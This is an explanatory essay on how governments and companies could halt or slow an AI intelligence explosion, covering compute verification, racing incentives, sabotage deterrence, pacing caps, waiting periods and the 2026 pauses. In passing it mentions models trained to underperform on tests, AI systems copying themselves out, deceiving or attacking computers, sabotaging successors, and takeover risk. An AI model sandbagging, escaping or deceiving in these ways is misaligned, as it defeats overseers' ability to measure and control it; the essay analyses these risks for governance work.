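Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. An undetected site of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, and 100 times as many in about four months. To find smaller sites, inspectors would need sales records and the help of local police, which a cheating government would be unlikely to give.

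Baker and colleagues also consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Someone working on a better algorithm may need far fewer. Verification is therefore most promising for the compute limit and least promising for the research ban. If better software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, the compute limit can be bypassed, and the ban is meant to prevent that. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on a fixed amount of compute could hold indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms make violations easier every year.

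### Why a government might race anyway

Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban. Shulman and Armstrong are more cautious in an abstract for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. They accept Chalmers's point that people may choose to hold back, but add that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, which may give states reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

Whether governments would halt depends largely on how great they think the danger is. In an invented example, two governments can each halt or race. If only one races, it gains 10 points of advantage and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, which is equally likely whether one or both race, since a single superintelligence would be enough to cause it. The table shows the expected result for one government.

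| What happens | Danger of catastrophe is 0.5% | Danger of catastrophe is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival halts | +5 | −90 |
| It halts and the rival races | −15 | −110 |
| Both race | −5 | −100 |

At 0.5%, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. A treaty would then need penalties as well as inspectors. For example, if inspectors caught and stopped a cheat half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 5 points to make cheating worse than complying.

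If the danger of catastrophe is 10%, neither government wants to race if the other halts, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Each should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival will halt is above 10%. In general, that chance must exceed the advantage divided by the expected loss from a catastrophe, here 10 ÷ 100. At a danger of 2%, the required chance is 50%, and at 0.5%, even certainty that the rival will halt isn't enough. Verification can help governments trust each other to halt, but it can't persuade them that the danger is real.

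The example supports Scher and colleagues' claim that even a 10% chance of extinction should motivate governments. Hunt similarly argues that no country gains from an arms race that could end with it losing control of its own military systems. Both arguments depend on what leaders believe. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. One professor's impression is weak evidence about Chinese leaders, but a government that held this view would see only the advantage of competing.

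Companies face a similar choice. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. If every company waits for the others, they may all keep racing even though each would prefer to stop. A government that can bind them all at once could end the deadlock. An agreement is harder to trust when more countries join. If each of ten countries has an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

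If a rival cheats on the agreement, Scher and colleagues propose that the other parties respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with action to disrupt the rival's project. But they admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Threatening sabotage instead

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. thezvi summarises and criticises their plan in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

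Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an attempt to build superintelligence would need huge training runs at large, conspicuous sites. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and sabotage it with cyberattacks, insiders or, as a last resort, missiles. Anyone who expected this would not make the attempt. They think a rough version of this situation will arise by default, and that states should make it more stable. They suggest agreeing on which projects are acceptable, setting out escalation steps in advance, using AI to assist inspections and building data centres far from cities.

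thezvi doubts that it would arise by default. The threat works only if each government believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will act to stop it, and will either succeed or start a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The approach of superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, so leaders would be tempted to pretend it wasn't happening.

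thezvi also questions whether limited sabotage would achieve much. The proposal predicts that it would delay a project by months, but he isn't sure of even that, or of how much a few months would help. Human saboteurs may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors. Missile strikes on data centres could easily lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concede part of this, describing deterrence as a "wicked problem" that would remain unstable and keep changing. Thezvi thinks governments should have the option ready, even if it is a poor plan to rely on.

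The threat of attack is best suited to a hardware-driven explosion, because outsiders can see a giant new data centre. A software-driven explosion on existing chips might look like ordinary data-centre activity. Governments also need to agree on what would justify an attack. If one government thinks automated AI research is enough and another thinks only superhuman machines are, the second could provoke an attack by automating its research while believing it was years away from justifying one.

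Sabotage could also support a treaty instead of replacing it. Scher and colleagues point out that chips gathered at declared sites are easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. An aggressor could also destroy them more easily.

### What a halt could cost

One common objection to a halt is that chips would pile up while it lasted and make progress faster afterward. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. When the ban ends, developers have about 16 times as many chips. If algorithm research has also continued, cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, each chip can do 27 times as much. Developers could suddenly train models with the equivalent of more than 400 times as much compute as before the ban.

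After a three-year halt, developers might make up the lost progress within months. Under a definition based only on speed, this would be an intelligence explosion, caused by the halt that was meant to prevent one. Chan and colleagues would not count it, because AI would not have caused the acceleration. Safety researchers would still have little time to study each new system before the next one arrived.

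If AI caught up completely after the halt, it would be roughly where it would have been without one, and people would have had three years to prepare. So the objection is weak if people use that time well, but serious if they mainly need experience with gradually improving systems. If it worked, the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would prevent most of the 27-fold gain from software. Governments could also limit chip production during the halt, or raise the compute limit in steps afterwards.

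In their draft, Scher and colleagues also discuss the danger that a country with a large stock of chips could abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they would have more warning, because rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. They think inspection and the will to enforce the agreement would make up for the shorter warning.

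A halt would also give up benefits, including medical ones. The exemptions for existing systems and specific applications would reduce the loss but not remove it. As a rough illustration, if more advanced AI would have saved ten million lives a year, a 20-year halt would mean 200 million more deaths, or 2.5% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points.

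Someone who puts the danger at 10% and expects a halt to remove most of it should accept the drawbacks of a halt, but someone who agrees with Thorstad that runaway growth is improbable may not. A halt that stops careful developers but misses a secret project could have all of those drawbacks without reducing the danger.

Governments could also abuse the powers they would need to enforce a halt, including central control of chips and the monitoring of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that without a halt, between one and ten people may end up controlling a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it isn't, people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent something that was never close.

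Some safeguards would help in either case. Baker and colleagues would restrict verification to large-scale computing, protect the information that inspectors collect, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. Protecting people from abuse of the research ban would be harder, because inspectors would be watching individuals and their work. Dropping the ban would not remove the problem, because algorithms would keep improving and lead inspectors to monitor ever smaller computers, including those in people's homes.

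## Slowing or pausing it under way

Governments that can't agree on a halt might still agree on a slowdown, which would make people lose fewer of AI's benefits. What a slowdown can achieve depends on what "intelligence explosion" means. If it means a sharp rise in the pace of AI progress, it lasts for months or years, and governments can prevent or end it by holding the pace down. If it means the arrival of a superhuman machine, or the moment when nobody can resist any longer, it happens at a single point in time, so governments could only postpone it. The delay would be worth having only if people used it to make that moment safer or to arrange a halt.

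In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) doubts that slowing down is enough. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand held up in front. He says the driver has to stop, and that slowing to 50 is not enough. Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. Allowing a second to react, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 28 metres from 50. Slowing down would therefore save a driver who first sees the edge at 40 metres, but would only slightly delay the fall of one who sees it at five. Someone who expects clear warning signs before people lose control of AI has a better case for a slowdown.

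### Five ways to limit the pace

Chan and colleagues list several tools for limiting the pace and give most of them only a line or two. They want governments to prepare these tools in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives much of the missing detail. The group, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, spent less than a week on these proposals and calls them tentative.

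One way to slow an intelligence explosion is to cap how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues don't suggest a unit or a number, but the cap could be set in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a cap of seven points a year would halve the pace. A government agency or licensed auditors would have to test unreleased models too, since a cap on released models wouldn't stop a company from using stronger models internally to build even better ones. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

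Overshooting is harder to deal with, because developers can't reliably predict a model's score before they train it. If the cap is seven points a year and a model comes out 12 points ahead of its predecessor after six months, the company would have to wait more than another year to use it, and would have a strong motive to use it secretly.

The AI Futures Project would therefore limit the inputs to AI progress and use the capability scores to check whether the limits work. Once AI can do all software engineering at the leading companies, those companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so the companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share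 to improve its models would pay for the compute and give its rivals the results. It could still cheat through its customers, for example by buying training data that a customer generated for it, so the proposal bans companies from buying such data or training on customers' conversations.

OpenAI prefers pauses at set capability levels. *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November 2026, proposes a series of thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each one, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. The length of a pause would thus depend on progress in safety rather than on a fixed schedule.

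OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore train its model to reason much better without crossing a threshold.

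Diario TI also notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals on the same day, which would give governments a much larger role. He wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block the training or use of a model.

Chan and colleagues also suggest conditions for companies to continue developing or deploying their systems, such as closely monitoring automated research. Companies would have to confine some tests and uses to isolated networks, so that a system can't copy itself elsewhere or act in the outside world. The conditions would also have to cover use inside the company.

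The AI Futures Project would turn them into a single limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming months leads to an irreversible AI takeover. A law might then allow each company a risk of, say, 1% a month. The group admits that this is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators allow. It offers 1% as an example of what might be achievable while staying ahead of China.

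If the limit on risk is monthly, a slowdown can increase the total risk. With three companies each at 1% a month, the total risk over 18 months is about 42%. If the slowdown stretches the same development over 36 months under the same limit, the total rises to about 66%. To keep the total from rising, the monthly limit would have to fall as development took longer.

Companies would also put pressure on the assessors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't evade, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law and another for its own use.

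Chan and colleagues propose that governments also prepare, with data-centre operators and AI companies, to pause specific workloads. An operator might stop a training run, or a group of AI agents running experiments, while hospitals and banks went on using the same data centre. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which is difficult because an agent designing an AI experiment looks much like one writing software for a customer. A company could also move the work elsewhere. Some AI companies, including Google, run their own data centres, so they would have to switch off their own research. But this may be the fastest of the tools, which makes it useful in an emergency while governments decide what to do next.

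### A minimum time between generations

A waiting period delays the use of a new model in building the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

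Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically, that AI would reach a critical level of capability six more generations after full recursive self-improvement begins. The table shows how long those generations would take if each had to wait before helping to build the next.

| Waiting period | If building each generation takes three months | If building each generation takes two weeks |
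|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 3 months |
| 14 days | 21 months | 6 months |
| 90 days | 3 years | 21 months |
| 9 months | 6 years | Nearly 5 years |

Anthropic's rule would make little difference at today's speed and add only about three months even in a very fast explosion. A 90-day rule would add a year and a half in either case. The real delays would be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research while the newest model waited.

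The wait takes up the largest share of the available time when research is fastest. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion therefore give up little by accepting its nine-month rule. Under that rule, the public would probably also get each model before the company used it for research, and a model would have to wait before it had a chance to sabotage its successor.

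Someone has to define the two dates, even if checking them seems easy. A company could keep training the same model and never declare it finished, or make many small improvements and claim that none of them advances the frontier. Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14 days, and much safety research also makes models more capable. A waiting period also needs a cap on the gains per generation, as does the minimum generation time that Ord's theorem suggests.

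### What two governments could do together

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, describes the United States and China slowing AI development together. The group calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing, but they delay it until 2040.

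In the scenario, countries publish all their AI research, which makes secret projects easier to spot and gives companies less reason to compete for discoveries. This would also help a secret project, which could use the discoveries without contributing any. Countries also adapt data centres so that inspectors can confirm that the chips only run existing models. The international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them.

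The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown in the United States alone could last about a year before China caught up. If both countries slowed down together, they could gain years, or even decades.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet, because the request was only for the means to slow down.

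In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said pacing does not mean halting training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

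OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public for the time being. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

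These pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically possible. Neither company needed new inspection technology or a treaty, and both could keep serving customers with their existing models. Anthropic delayed its next model in the month it first sold shares to the public, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause.

They are no evidence that rivals would also stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. A company can release a model months after training it, so these releases don't show that Google would have refused a joint pause. But Google had no obligation to join one. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

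The pauses also applied to only part of the loop. A company that delays pretraining can still improve the models it has. If it only withholds a model from the public, its own staff may keep using that model for research, and outsiders know even less about what it can do. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which addresses this problem more directly.

The US government has so far not limited the pace of AI development. In June, Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to also require tests for automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The government did set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and the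 White House and leading companies signed a voluntary accord. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he was still asking for a law on 30 November.

Voluntary promises have proved hard to keep in full. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access, but thezvi reports that it is less than an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A law that relied on such evaluators would have to specify what they may see.

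### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers, so studying them was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Models now deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

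MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that alignment isn't the only thing to prepare for. They expect AI that can do research to bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. People would face a rapid series of what they call *grand challenges*, which require important decisions that are hard to reverse. A common view is that an aligned superintelligence could solve all of these, so people need only get alignment right. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave some of the challenges to it, but not those in three situations:

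- The challenge arises before superintelligent help is available.
- The help arrives in time, but the opportunity to act has already passed.
- People's earlier choices affect when they get the help and how they use it.

Applying these tests takes judgement, but for some familiar problems the answers might look like this:

| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligent help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New biological weapons | No | An attack could come before the help does |
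| A small group using AI to seize power | No | The winners would decide what later AI systems work on |
| Rights for digital beings | Partly | AI could advise on the ethics, but companies may already depend on owning such beings |
| Sharing resources in space | Partly | Few people can use them yet, but countries may share more readily before they know who will be ahead |
| Cures for most diseases | Yes | People suffer while they wait, but a late cure still works |

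Alignment itself can't wait, because people would have no good reason to trust the advice of a superintelligence that they had failed to align.

A slowdown helps most with problems that people have to solve at human speed. If AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in 12 months and a country needs 24 months to build enough vaccine factories, governments could halve the pace of AI so that the factories are ready by the time AI can design the virus. A slowdown might not help with computer security, where Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up both attack and defence. Halving the pace of AI might slow both and leave the balance as it was. If a problem can safely wait for AI's help, a slowdown only delays that help.

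Much of the useful work is therefore outside AI laboratories. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and build defences against biological attacks. They also want legal safeguards against governments abusing AI, and expect some of these to take years.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a slowdown is that careful developers would slow down and hand the lead to careless ones. Within one country, a law that binds every company is a good answer. But it wouldn't bind China, and Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

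The AI Futures Project replies that American companies have room to slow down. It estimates their lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. The companies are also bad at keeping secrets from foreign governments. If they race to a superhuman system, China may steal it almost at once, so time spent on security could leave them with a larger lead when it matters. And if China came close to overtaking them, they could speed up again. This is a good case for slowing down for some months, but that would leave little time for anything that takes years.

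Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. These measures would let the United States slow down alone, but they could make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may decide not to join a slowdown.

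Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause are the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the dispute is about whether China would agree, and better verification could help settle it. If he would not, no treaty would resolve his objection.

Safety researchers also need capable models to study, so slowing down might slow their work. This is a stronger objection to a long halt than to a modest slowdown, because researchers still have much to learn from current models. It also affects when a slowdown would be most useful. The AI Futures Project points out that most of the delay from a fixed limit on research compute comes while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer the delay to come later, when AI systems are more dangerous but also better at helping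 with safety research.

Waiting is also risky, because a slowdown that starts late in an accelerating process gains much less time, and by then a government may have changed its mind or missed the milestone. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start, at the latest, when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favour a moderate trial, partly so that governments learn how to do it.

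Whoever controls a slowdown could also abuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Rules that require a judgement about risk are the easiest to abuse this way. Rules that set fixed shares of compute are safer, because everybody can see whether they apply to all companies equally.

Temporary measures also lapse. Anthropic's delay runs until January. Amodei promises to extend it if security isn't good enough by then, but Anthropic will decide whether it is. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would be harder to abandon, because a qualified agency could extend it. OpenAI's thresholds would last until developers had shown that their safeguards worked, provided someone other than the developers judged whether they did.

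An agreement between countries can become more dangerous to end the longer it lasts, because unused chips pile up. Plan A proposes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement broke down, both sides would stand to lose the chips they might otherwise use to race.
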